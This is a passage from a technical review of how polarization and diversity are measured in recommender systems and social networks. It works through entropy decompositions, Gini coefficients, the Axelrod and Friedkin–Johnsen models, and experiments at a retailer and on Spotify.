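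To see whether the correction helps, they checked how well each score separated polarized from unpolarized networks among 203 Twitter networks. They labelled 183 themselves, mainly by reading samples of the tweets, and took the other 20 labels from an earlier study. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the uncorrected scores reached between 0.20 and 0.53. The correction improved them by 38% to 220%, and every corrected score did better than the best uncorrected one. After correction, the simple E-I index was among the best, so the choice of score mattered less than the comparison with random networks.

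The test is limited because its 183 networks all came from one Finnish election campaign, and the researchers labelled any network with "election" in a hashtag as polarized. Corrected scores are also harder to interpret on their own, so Salloum and colleagues suggest reporting the raw score alongside the score expected by chance.

Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, object that the correction is an afterthought. The result depends on which features the shuffling preserves, and it isn't clear whether users should keep their group labels in the shuffled networks. They also show that the correction can make a score worse. In a ring of 5,000 users in which the two groups alternate, everyone's neighbours belong to the other group, so the score should be negative. The correction moved several negative scores closer to 0 or made them positive.

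They trace part of the bias in random-walk controversy to its marked users. A walk that starts at a marked user has already arrived, so it counts as having stayed on its own side. Not starting walks at marked users removed the bias in their random networks. Their own measure, DSP, doesn't use marked users. It starts a walk from every user, calculates what share of the walks reaching each user comes from each group, and weights the shares so that a network where everyone is linked to everyone else scores 0. The scale runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. In networks linking members of the United States Congress who sponsored the same bills, DSP generally rose between the 1970s and the 2010s but stayed below 0.16.

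DSP scores still need to be compared with scores on shuffled networks. DSP's expected score of 0 on random networks holds when group labels are unrelated to the links. Under that condition, random-walk controversy was also low, at about 0.08 in networks of 10,000 users. Salloum and colleagues, who used an algorithm to choose the groups, found an average random-walk controversy of about 0.45 in shuffled networks with fewer than four links per user. Their networks were also smaller and had more dominant users, but choosing the groups by algorithm probably accounts for much of the difference, and DSP does not correct for this. On the Finnish networks, DSP separated polarized from unpolarized cases only about as well as random-walk controversy did.

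Preti and colleagues also show how much group size can affect the E-I index. In a random network where 90% of users are in one group, 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of links fall within groups by chance. The index is then 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, even though the network isn't divided. A version that compares the number of links within and between groups with the number possible gives 0.

Random networks show whether a polarization score gives false positives, while artificial networks with built-in camps show whether it detects polarization that is there. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026) builds networks of friendly and hostile links around two camps, then gives more and more of the links the wrong sign, making them friendly instead of hostile or the reverse. All five measures it tests tend to fall as this noise increases, and the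 camps remain detectable at higher noise levels in denser networks. An analyst can run a similar check on any score before applying it to a platform.

### Content, preferences and opinions

A polarization formula can be applied to what a system shows, what it infers about users, or what people say they think. The results can differ across these three kinds of data, and evidence of polarization in one does not establish it in the others.

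Dash and colleagues used measures from research on residential segregation to compare the genres that different groups of simulated film viewers reached by following recommendations. Google Play separated the groups most and IMDb least. The result does not show what anyone came to like.

Preferences estimated from behaviour can only reflect items that the person came across. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, for example, builds each user's starting vector from the categories of products they rated well, minus the categories of those they rated badly. Suppose the four users in Case C enjoy all four categories equally, but the system shows two of them only news and sport and the other two only music and film. Preferences estimated from their clicks will form two camps, with a variance of pairwise distances of 0.22, although their tastes are identical.

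Low activity can make users look polarized. One score in the survey by Wang and colleagues subtracts a user's likes for one side from their likes for the other and divides by the total, giving a value from −1 to 1. Two peaks near the ends of the distribution of scores count as a sign of polarization. But anyone who has liked only one post scores −1 or 1. If every user liked one post at random, the population would look perfectly polarized, whereas about half would score 0 if everyone liked two.

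Surveys ask people directly, but they also measure different kinds of polarization. Starnini and colleagues distinguish the distance between people's positions, the consistency of their answers across issues, how far apart they believe the political parties to be, and how much they dislike the other side. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X changed political opinions without significantly changing dislike of the other side. People can also see the same content and disagree about it. All four users in Case B could read the same article about immigration and split evenly over it, and every measure computed from their recommendations would still be 0.

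## Why individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while the choices of the whole population become less varied. *Social Physics* (2026), a review that covers recommender systems, calls this the "diversity paradox". An experiment at a large retailer found signs of it, but an experiment at Spotify found nearly the reverse, so the review is wrong to describe it as a general effect of recommendation. Both results are mathematically possible when diversity is measured by entropy.

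### Splitting pooled entropy into two parts

Suppose n users have lists of equal length, and $p_{uc}$ is the share of user u's list that falls in category c. The pooled share of a category is then its average over users, $\bar p_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u p_{uc}$, and the pooled entropy is

$$H_{pool} = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_u \sum_c p_{uc}\log_2 \bar p_c$$

The logarithm of $\bar p_c$ equals $\log_2 p_{uc} - \log_2 (p_{uc}/\bar p_c)$. Substituting this splits the sum in two:

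$$H_{pool} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_u H_u}_{\text{average entropy per user}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_u\sum_c p_{uc}\log_2\frac{p_{uc}}{\bar p_c}}_{\text{how much users differ}}$$

The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each user's mix of categories with the pooled mix and averages the results. It is 0 when every user has the same mix and positive otherwise, so pooled entropy is never lower than the average entropy per user.

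User 1 in Case A gets only news, which makes up a quarter of the pool, so this user's comparison gives log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. The other three users give the same value. The four cases then split as follows:

| Case | Average entropy per user (bits) | Divergence between users (bits) | Pooled entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate interests | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B: same hits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: two camps | 1 | 1 | 2 |
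| D: ring of overlaps | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a platform moves from Case A to Case B, individual diversity rises by 1 bit and collective diversity falls by 1 bit. Each user gains a second category, but the differences between users, which contributed 2 bits to collective diversity, disappear. In general, when the average entropy per user rises, collective diversity still falls if the divergence between users drops by a larger amount.

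Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, explain the effect with almost the same example. Four users each consume a single item, different from the others', and a recommender then leads all four to consume the same two items.

When a recommender makes each user's list more varied, the effect on collective diversity depends on which items it adds. Suppose the service starts from Case A and swaps one item in each list for something from another user's speciality. If each user gets an item from the next user's speciality, the result is Case D. Average entropy per user rises from 0 to 1 bit, and pooled entropy stays at 2 bits. Now suppose everyone gets the news story N1 instead. User 1 still has N1 and N2, and the others have one item from their own speciality plus N1. Average entropy per user rises to 0.75 bits, but news now takes five of the eight recommendations,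 so pooled entropy falls to 1.55 bits. The divergence falls from 2 bits in Case A to 0.80.

How collective diversity can change also depends on the starting point. In Case A, the pool is already spread evenly over the four categories, so no recommender could raise its entropy. Starting from Case B, almost any change of category for one user would raise the pool's entropy.

An audit that computes item entropy on recommendation lists of a fixed length will never find individual and collective diversity moving in opposite directions. A list of L different items always has an item-level entropy of log₂ L, as the section on single-list measures showed, so the first term of the split is fixed and pooled item entropy changes only by as much as the divergence does. The effect can appear when the analyst counts categories instead of items, or when people consume different amounts or repeat items.

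### When users consume different amounts

Users' consumption histories usually differ in length, but the split still holds if each user's entropy is weighted by that user's share of all consumption. *The Divergence Index* (2015), a paper on measuring segregation, uses this kind of weighted average to combine the entropies of areas of different sizes. It credits the economist Henri Theil with the underlying result that entropy splits exactly into a part between groups and an average part within them.

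The sum fails if the average gives every person equal weight. For example, one reader might read 98 news stories and another might read one news story and one sports report. Their entropies are 0 bits and 1 bit, so the plain average is 0.5. But news makes up 99% of the pool, whose entropy is only 0.08 bits. Subtracting the average from the pool's entropy would give a "difference between users" of −0.42, which is meaningless. Weighting the readers by their shares of the items read, 0.98 and 0.02, gives an average of 0.02 and a divergence of 0.06.

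Most studies report a plain average of individual diversity so that each person counts equally. This is reasonable, but analysts then can't interpret the gap between that average and collective diversity as the difference between users.

### The same split in ecology

Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the species in one meadow with those in a whole region. In the terms Robert Whittaker introduced, alpha diversity is the average diversity within a site, beta diversity is the difference between sites, and gamma diversity is the diversity of the whole landscape. Whittaker related them by the formula gamma = alpha × beta.

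Raising 2 to the power of each entropy turns the sum into this product. The product is an effective number of categories, the entropy counterpart of the Herfindahl index's effective number of items. In Case A, the average user has 1 effective category and there are 4 effectively different users, so the pool has 1 × 4 = 4 effective categories. Case B gives 2 × 1 = 2, and Cases C and D both give 2 × 2 = 4.

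The beta value of 2 fits Case C, which has two groups with nothing in common. Case D also has a beta value of 2, although it has no groups. The divergence compares each user only with the pool, not with other users, so it can't distinguish separate groups from a ring.

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of these measures, applies the product to each site separately, and the same can be done for each user. A site's beta value measures how unusual the site is within the region. Suppose three of the four users get one news story and one sports clip each, and the fourth gets a song and a film. All four have an alpha value of 2, but the first three each have a beta value of 1.33 and the fourth has a beta value of 4. An average would hide that the fourth user accounts for most of the difference between users. A platform could use the individual values to find such people.

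### Why the Gini coefficient does not split this way

Much of the research on recommenders measures collective diversity with the Gini coefficient, which has no equivalent of the divergence term. For example, one user's consumption might be 60% news and 40% sport, and another's all news. Over these two categories, their Gini coefficients are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. Their pooled consumption is 80% news and 20% sport, and its Gini coefficient is also 0.3. The gap between the collective and average individual values is therefore 0, as it would be if their consumption were identical. With entropy, the pooled value is 0.72 bits, the individual average is 0.49 and the divergence is 0.24.

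The gap vanishes because both users prefer news to sport. When everyone ranks the items in the same order, the pooled Gini equals the average of the individual Ginis, even if some people's preferences are stronger than others'.

This comparison also assumes that every Gini coefficient covers the same catalogue, but the individual and collective coefficients in the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues don't. If one rises while the other falls, that is still a finding, but no formula connects the two coefficients.

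### Fleder and Hosanagar's market

Many customers felt that recommendations had introduced them to new products, while some researchers suspected that recommenders made hits bigger. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) set out to reconcile these beliefs by studying collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers have bought.

One model has two products, white and black, and one group of similar customers. Without recommendations, a customer buys white with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more in the group so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. White's market share settles at p(1 − r) if black takes a permanent lead and at p(1 − r) + r if white does.

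With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, white ends up with either 35% or 85% of sales. Fleder and Hosanagar calculate the probabilities as 27% and 73%. The expected distance from an even split is 0.27 × 0.15 + 0.73 × 0.35, or about 0.30, compared with 0.20 without recommendations, so sales become more concentrated on average. In about a quarter of cases, though, the less popular product wins because it happened to sell well early on, and sales are then slightly less concentrated than without recommendations.

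This model leaves out the many overlapping groups that a real recommender serves, so they also built a simulation. It places 50 consumers and 50 products at random on a two-dimensional map of tastes. Consumers prefer products close to them, but at first they know only some of the mainstream products near the centre and a few near their own position. In each period, every consumer buys either one product they know or nothing. A recommendation makes the consumer permanently aware of a product and makes it more attractive for that one purchase.

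Fleder and Hosanagar simulated consumers buying products for 200 periods without recommendations and 200 periods with them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of two collaborative filters. The standard filter recommends the product most popular among similar customers. The discounting filter first divides this popularity by each product's total sales, so that it doesn't keep suggesting obvious hits.

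| Average over 1,000 runs | Before recommendations | Standard filter | Discounting filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

People learned of more products under both filters, but sales also became more concentrated. A customer could therefore discover new products while the market as a whole became less diverse.

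For purchases, individual and collective diversity moved in opposite directions only under the discounting filter. People bought a wider range of products, while the Gini coefficient rose only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74, and fell in 17% of the runs. Under the standard filter, people bought a narrower range and sales became more concentrated, so both kinds of diversity fell. The paper's best-known result is therefore a small effect of one of its two recommenders, unless we count knowing about a product as individual diversity.

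The filters also raised the firm's total sales because consumers bought something more often. Some of the extra variety under the discounting filter may come from these extra purchases.

The concentration came mostly from the extra attractiveness of recommended products. When recommendations only informed people about products, the standard filter raised the Gini by 1.4% and the discounting filter lowered it by 1.4%. Concentration also weakened when consumers grew tired of products they had recently bought. With a strong taste for variety, the discounting filter lowered the Gini by 0.03, because people ignored suggestions they had already tried and accepted less familiar ones.

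Fleder and Hosanagar then tried cruder recommenders in the same market:

| What the system recommends | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The single best-seller | 0.81 |
| The five best-sellers | 0.85 |

Recommending only the best-seller concentrated sales no more than the standard collaborative filter did. Many consumers ignored the best-seller because it didn't suit them. They accepted the collaborative filter's suggestions more often because those products were popular among people with similar tastes.

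Both collaborative filters concentrate sales compared with a market without recommendations. But if customers would otherwise have followed a list of five best-sellers, the same filters spread sales out, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.85 to 0.81 and 0.74.

### Seeing further from the same place

Another programmer wrote a simplified version of this simulation to explain the result. It has 48 customers and 48 products. Each customer makes 75 choices, and the system recommends the product most popular in the customer's community. In one run all the customers form a single community, and in another they form 24 communities of two.

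Customers in the single community tried more products on average than customers in the pairs (3.5 compared with 2.4), but their choices were more concentrated overall, with a Gini coefficient of 0.79 compared with 0.52. One product accounted for more than 1,500 of the 3,600 choices in the single community, while no product accounted for more than a tenth in the pairs. A bigger community exposes each customer to more people's choices, but everyone in it sees the same ones.

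The programmer picked these two runs because they show the effect clearly. Most of the gain in average individual diversity comes from one customer in the single community, who tried 38 products. Without that customer, the average is about 2.8. The difference in concentration doesn't depend on one customer in this way.

### An experiment at a large retailer

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the idea with data from an experiment that a large North American retailer ran on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. The experiment included 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Most users saw no recommendations. About 137,000 saw a panel of products that buyers of the item on the page had also bought, and about 125,000 saw a panel based on what other people had viewed.

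Lee and Hosanagar sorted products into narrow subcategories and computed the Gini coefficient of sales over them. Because the coefficient depends on the number of users, they repeatedly sampled the larger control group to make the comparison fair. Purchases were significantly more concentrated in both groups that saw recommendations, and most concentrated in the group whose recommendation panel was based on purchases.

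They repeated the analysis within each of the retailer's 16 departments. The panel based on purchases significantly raised concentration in seven departments, and the panel based on views did so in four. In home and pet products, for example, the Gini coefficient was 0.68 without recommendations and 0.80 with the panel based on purchases. In clothing it was 0.74 with and without the panel. Sales did not become significantly more even in any department. When they counted individual products instead of subcategories, concentration rose significantly in every department.

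The results for individuals are much weaker. Lee and Hosanagar computed a Gini coefficient for each buyer over all subcategories, including those the buyer never bought from. The averages were all about 0.998, and the recommendations barely changed them. As with the 1,000-song catalogue, almost everyone scores close to 1 when the coefficient covers so many subcategories, which left very little room for recommendations to make a difference. Most buyers also bought only one item during the experiment, and a single purchase can't be diverse. The experiment is strong evidence that collective diversity fell, but it provides little evidence about individual diversity at the retailer as a whole.

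The results were clearer for films, where collective diversity fell and individual diversity rose, both significantly, although only 993 people bought any. Lee and Hosanagar drew a network of genres, joining two genres with a line if any customer bought from both. The network had more lines with the panel based on purchases, so more customers were buying across genres. But comedy, the leading genre with this panel, had a share of sales 11 percentage points higher than action had as the leading genre in the control group.

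The same happened across the whole shop. The five biggest subcategories grew from 10.0% to 14.5% of sales. On average, they shared customers with 51.8 other subcategories, up from 36.2. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that customers explored more, but in correlated ways. Buyers who saw the panel also bought about 5% more items each, which would add some links between subcategories even if their habits had not changed.

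The least popular quarter of subcategories had higher cumulative sales with recommendations than without them, even though their share of sales fell. If a niche product goes from 10 of 100 items sold to 11 of 130, its sales grow by 10% while its share falls from 10% to 8.5%. The Gini coefficient reflects only the change in shares, so it counts this as a loss of diversity. A small producer who needs enough revenue to stay in business might still welcome the change.

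### An experiment on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues examined an experiment that seems to show the opposite. Between 18 April and 2 May 2019, Spotify showed ten podcasts on the home screen of 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service. For about half of them, a model chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic information. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country.

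Holtz and colleagues report that personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%, lowered individual diversity by 11.51% and raised "aggregate diversity" by 5.96%.

The individual measure is the entropy of each person's streams across 13 podcast categories. Average entropy fell by 11.51% among people who streamed at least one podcast, but rose by 21.16% across all users. It rose overall because people who streamed nothing have an entropy of 0, and personalization turned many of them into listeners, increasing the number of listeners by 36.33%. With 36.33% more listeners and 11.51% less entropy per listener, the average across all users should change by a factor of 1.3633 × 0.8849, or about 1.21, which accounts for almost the entire rise.

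Neither figure alone shows whether personalization narrowed anyone's listening, because the new listeners might have had narrower interests than the people who would have listened anyway. To separate the two groups, Holtz and colleagues used age, gender and account age to estimate how likely each user was to have streamed a podcast regardless of the recommendations. Among people who would have listened in either case, they estimate that personalization lowered entropy by 11.29%. This is evidence that personalization narrowed individual listening, provided that those three characteristics are enough to tell the groups apart.

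Measured diversity also depends on how podcasts are labeled. A podcast can have several category labels, and the study divides each stream evenly among them. A person who streams one podcast with four labels therefore has an entropy of 2 bits, while a person who streams five podcasts labeled only as comedy has an entropy of 0. People who listened only because of the personalized recommendations streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average, so the number of labels per podcast could affect the results considerably. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in individual diversity came from podcasts with fewer labels.

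The measure behind "aggregate diversity" is

$$ID = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[1-\cos(\Gamma_j,\bar\Gamma)\right]^2$$

where $\Gamma_j$ is the vector of category shares for listener j and $\bar\Gamma$ is the average vector over all n listeners. It measures how far people are from the average listener, so it plays the same role as the divergence between users and not that of pooled entropy. In the four cases it is 0.25 for A, 0 for B, and 0.09 for both C and D. Moving from Case A to Case C would lower it by almost two thirds, although the pooled categories are exactly as even as before.

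On Spotify, the measure of how much listeners differ from one another rose from 0.710 to 0.753, while the average entropy of individual listeners fell. These changes push pooled entropy in opposite directions, so the two headline results don't establish whether the pooled mix of categories became more or less even.

Holtz and colleagues also measured collective diversity in the sense used here. The Gini coefficient of streams over the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Listening therefore spread more evenly across podcasts, even though individuals listened to a narrower range of categories.

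Most of the effects came from the home screen, where the recommendations appeared. Entropy was 17.70% lower for streams that started there and 3.31% lower for streams that started elsewhere in the app. After the experiment ended, the differences between the groups quickly shrank and some disappeared, which suggests that the podcasts had not lastingly changed what people looked for.

### What decides the direction

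The two experiments had different comparison groups. The retailer's control group saw no panel, so the panel added a new source of shared suggestions. Spotify's control group saw what amounted to a best-seller list for people of their age, gender and country, so personalization replaced shared suggestions with separate ones. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a single recommender did both, concentrating sales compared with no recommendations and spreading them out compared with a best-seller list.

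The systems also learned from different data. The retailer's panels relied on what other customers had bought or viewed, and the system recalculated similarities every three days, so a product that sold well through the panel could appear in it more often. Spotify's model matched podcasts to each person's own music, and its recommendations did not change during the experiment, so listeners' choices could not affect what others saw. A longer experiment with regular retraining might have produced a less even spread of podcasts.

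Holtz and colleagues add that they counted categories within each person's listening, while Lee and Hosanagar focused on the distribution of sales. This difference explains part of the disagreement about individual diversity but less of the one about collective diversity, because both teams computed a pooled Gini coefficient and got opposite results. Sales became more concentrated at the retailer, and streams became less concentrated on Spotify.

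Personalization doesn't guarantee that customers get different recommendations. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated market, the standard collaborative filter gave every customer a personal recommendation, but their purchases became more alike because the recommendations were based on overlapping groups of customers. Giving popular products less weight weakens this effect, but it didn't always reverse it in their simulation. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated Amazon shoppers over time and found that most recommenders broadened individual purchases and concentrated collective ones. But the recommender that broadened individual purchases most left collective diversity almost unchanged when shoppers always followed its recommendations.

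Individual and collective diversity can also rise together while users become more alike. In the entropy split, this happens when each person's collection broadens by more than the differences between people shrink. That would fit the iTunes study by Hosanagar and colleagues, where overlap between users rose and concentration fell.

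## Why neighbours can grow alike while the population splits

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation in which people copy those around them. Neighbours only ever become more alike, but the population can still end up as separate regions with nothing in common.

### Axelrod's model of culture

*Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, a mathematical analysis of the simulation, states the simulation's two assumptions, that people are more likely to interact with others who share many of their attributes and that interacting makes them share more. Axelrod used language as an example. People talk more to those who speak as they do, and talking makes their speech more similar.

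The basic version has 100 people on a 10 × 10 grid. Each person's culture has five features, such as language, religion or dress, and each feature takes one of ten values, so we can write a culture as a five-digit number. At each step the program picks a random person and one of that person's neighbours to the north, south, east or west. The two interact with a probability equal to the share of features they have in common. If they do, the person copies one of the neighbour's features that differs from their own. For example, 12345 and 12340 share four of five features, so they interact with probability 0.8, and become identical if they do.

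No rule makes anyone less like a neighbour, but two neighbours with nothing in common never interact. When cultures start out random, about 59% of neighbouring pairs (0.9⁵) have nothing in common. Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

*Model 10*, a tutorial that rebuilds the simulation in code, prints the result of one run of 100,000 steps. It left 97 people with the culture 02696 and three people, in one corner, with 86932, which differs on every feature. The distance between two people can be defined as the share of features on which they differ. Random cultures have predictable values at the start, and we can work out the final ones from the printed grid:

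| | Start (expected) | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between neighbours | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Average distance over all pairs | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Variance of pairwise distances | 0.018 | 0.055 |

Axelrod called the outcome "global polarization" because separate regions survived, not because people moved further apart. The average distance over all pairs fell almost as much as the distance between neighbours. The variance of pairwise distances tripled because a few pairs ended up with nothing in common while nearly all the others were identical.

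Axelrod found that the number of regions rises with the number of values per feature and falls with the number of features, because both affect how likely neighbours are to start with nothing in common. With 15 features and ten values per feature, 21% of random neighbours would start with nothing in common. With five features and 20 values per feature, 77% would. The number of regions also falls when people can interact over longer distances and, surprisingly, when the territory grows beyond a certain size.

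Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, note that diversity in this model collapses if cultures sometimes change at random, because one random change can give two neighbours a feature in common, letting them start to converge. Klemm and colleagues, in *Global culture* (2003), found that distinct cultural regions still persist in the limit of an infinitely large population, because the time needed to erase them grows without bound.

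### Four people and two links

The average distance over all pairs fell in Axelrod's model, but it can rise while neighbours converge. Suppose four people hold opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Person 1 is linked with person 2, and person 3 with person 4. Neighbour distance is the average gap between linked people's opinions.

| | Opinions of persons 1 to 4 | Links | Neighbour distance | Variance |
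|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 | 1–2, 3–4 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Opinions change | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1–2, 3–4 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the links change | −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 | 1–3, 2–4 | 0 | 0.09 |

In the second row, linked people agree completely, and the variance has risen from 0.09 to its maximum. In the third row, nobody's opinion has changed, but each person has dropped a contact who disagreed and linked to one who agrees, so neighbour distance has fallen as far as in the second row. Neighbour distance can therefore fall while polarization, measured as variance, becomes extreme, or without any change in opinion.

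The two measures can diverge because they cover different pairs. The variance depends on the gaps between all pairs of people:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

Neighbour distance covers only linked pairs. On a service with a million users who have 100 friends each, there are 50 million links but about 500 billion pairs, so neighbour distance covers 0.01% of the pairs. It can be small while the population is widely spread, even if a path of links connects everyone. For example, if 101 people have positions evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and each is linked to the next, neighbour distance is 0.02 but the variance is 0.34.

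Compromise between friends cannot by itself produce the second row. If persons 1 and 2 met halfway, both would end at 0, and so would persons 3 and 4, which would reduce both neighbour distance and variance to 0. For the population to split, something else must also happen. For example, a platform might change who influences whom, or each pair might become more extreme together.

### A platform that tries to reduce disagreement

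Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, modelled a platform that changes who influences whom. They used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person has an innate opinion $s_i$, which never changes, and an expressed opinion $z_i$, which does. At each step, people update their expressed opinion to an average of their own innate opinion and their contacts' expressed opinions:

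$$z_i = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between persons i and j. The updates continue until the opinions settle.

Suppose four people have innate opinions −1, −1, 1 and 1, and every link has weight 1. If the first person is linked with the second and the third with the fourth, everyone hears only their own view and no opinion changes. The variance is then 1, and disagreement, the sum of squared differences over the links, is 0. If the first is linked with the third and the second with the fourth, the opinions settle at −1/3, −1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The variance falls to 0.11, but disagreement rises to 0.89. Li and Zhao describe the same trade-off with a network of six people.

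Let P be polarization, measured as the sum of squared distances from the mean opinion, D the disagreement, and I the sum of squared gaps between people's expressed and innate opinions. Once opinions have settled, P + 2D + I is the same for a given set of innate opinions, however people are linked. In the example the total is 4 both for the links within camps (4 + 0 + 0) and for the links between them (0.44 + 1.78 + 1.78). Reducing disagreement must therefore increase polarization, the gap between expressed and innate opinions, or both.

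Since D and I can't be negative, expressed opinions in this model are never more polarized than innate ones. Polarization rises only when the links between people moderate their opinions less than before.

Chitra and Musco then added a "network administrator", which stands in for a feed algorithm. In each round, opinions settle, and the administrator then changes the link weights to minimize disagreement. The total change in weights can't exceed a fraction ε of the original weights (both measured as the square root of a sum of squares). Each person's total link weight must also stay the same, so the administrator can't reduce disagreement by making people interact less.

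They tested this on two networks, one of 548 Twitter users who discussed a 2013 election in Delhi and one of 556 users who posted in Reddit's politics forum. They estimated expressed opinions from the tone of each user's posts, then used the model to infer innate opinions. Polarization rose more than 40-fold after the administrator changed 40% of the total link weight. With ε at 0.5, it rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter.

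These multiples are so large partly because polarization was tiny at first. The variance on a scale from −1 to 1 can't exceed 1, so a 700-fold rise means that it started below 0.0015, when the Reddit users expressed almost identical opinions. Chitra and Musco call this a "fragile consensus". They show how it arises in a random network with two equal camps whose innate opinions are −1 and 1. If the average person has m contacts in the other camp, the variance is

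$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{(1+2m)^2}$$

The number of contacts within a person's own camp has no effect. The disagreement per person works out to 2m/(1 + 2m)².

| Contacts in the other camp (m) | Variance | Disagreement per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reducing the number of contacts in the other camp from ten to one raises the variance 49-fold. Disagreement also rises at first, because the remaining contacts across camps now differ much more. It falls only when few such contacts are left. This may explain why disagreement rose on the Reddit network for any ε below 0.7, even though the administrator was trying to reduce it. Li and Zhao's review describes disagreement as shrinking in this study, which is not true of the Reddit network.

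The study's remedy adds a penalty to the administrator's goal, equal to 0.2 times the sum of the squared link weights. This discourages large weights, so the administrator spreads its changes over many links instead of a few. With the penalty, polarization rose by at most 4% for any ε, and disagreement by at most 5%. But the administrator's goal was to reduce disagreement, so the remedy may work largely by leaving the administrator with little influence.

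In the model, cutting contact between camps can undo a consensus, but the study did not observe anyone's opinion changing. The result also depends on changing link weights by 40%, a sizeable intervention.

### Friend recommendations

Platforms also change links more directly, by suggesting people to follow. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, using random networks of 400 users and about 5,500 links. They varied the starting network's modularity, which is how separate its communities are, and its homophily, which is the probability that a user holds their community's opinion instead of a random one.

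Users then influenced one another while an algorithm suggested new contacts. Each time a user accepted a suggestion, the program deleted one of the user's existing links at random, to reflect people's limited attention. Cinus and colleagues ran each setting 500 times with the recommender and compared the results with those from the same networks without it. They used two models of opinion change. In one, users move towards a contact's opinion only if it is already close to their own. In the other, users share evidence about a factual question.

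They compared neighbour correlation, a local measure, with random-walk controversy, a network-wide measure that is high when random paths through the network rarely cross from one side of the opinion scale to the other.

When most users shared their community's opinion but the communities were still well connected, every recommender raised neighbour correlation. Their effects on random-walk controversy differed. A recommender based on the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between users' direct contacts, generally lowered controversy slightly. Personalized PageRank, which suggests the people a random walk from the user visits most often, generally raised it, as did SALSA, an algorithm behind Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature.

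Cinus and colleagues suggest that random-walk algorithms make communities more separate because they can find candidates throughout a user's community, while the Jaccard recommender considers only the immediate neighbourhood. The measure may also contribute to this difference, because it uses random walks too. An algorithm that adds links where random walks already go will tend to keep later walks in the same area.

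The table gives the change caused by Personalized PageRank under the first model of opinion change. The last two columns come from a version in which users were more likely to drop contacts who disagreed with them.

| Homophily, modularity | Neighbour correlation, random unfollowing | Random-walk controversy, random unfollowing | Neighbour correlation, unfollowing by opinion | Random-walk controversy, unfollowing by opinion |
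|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.05 | −0.03 | +0.13 | +0.64 | +0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.95 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.39 | +0.13 |
| 0.8, 0.05 | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| 0.8, 0.95 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.15 |

In the first row, with random unfollowing, users became slightly less like their contacts while the network-wide score rose. This network had almost no camps at first, since few users held their community's opinion and the communities were hardly separate. The rise might therefore be an artefact, because a few users with very many links can raise this score without any camps, and recommenders of this kind tend to favour such users. The study did not compare the final networks with shuffled versions, which would test this.

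Unfollowing based on opinion raised neighbour correlation far more than it raised random-walk controversy, especially in networks with well-connected communities. Much of the rise in correlation may come from users choosing contacts who already agreed with them, as in the third row of the four-person table.

Cinus and colleagues also tested replacing some of Personalized PageRank's suggestions. Suggesting people with different opinions worked better than suggesting random or popular people, and replacing a small share was enough to reverse the effect on both scores. The simulation didn't model whether real users would accept such suggestions less often.

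### Five measures in one simulation

The models so far change links or opinions but don't recommend items. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, a 2025 study by Tang, Huang and Sang, combines an item recommender with a social network and tracks five measures.

Each item in the simulation belongs to one or more categories, and each user has a preference vector with one number per category. At each step the recommender gives every user a list of 20 items. An item is more likely to be included the better it matches a blend of the user's own vector and the average vector of the user's social contacts. One parameter sets how strongly the match counts, from random recommendations to strict personalization, and another sets how much weight the contacts' average gets in the blend.

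The user then likes or dislikes each item. If m is the match between the item and the user's preferences, from −1 to 1, the probability of a like is

$$p = \frac{(1+m)^\beta}{(1+m)^\beta + (1-m)^\beta}$$

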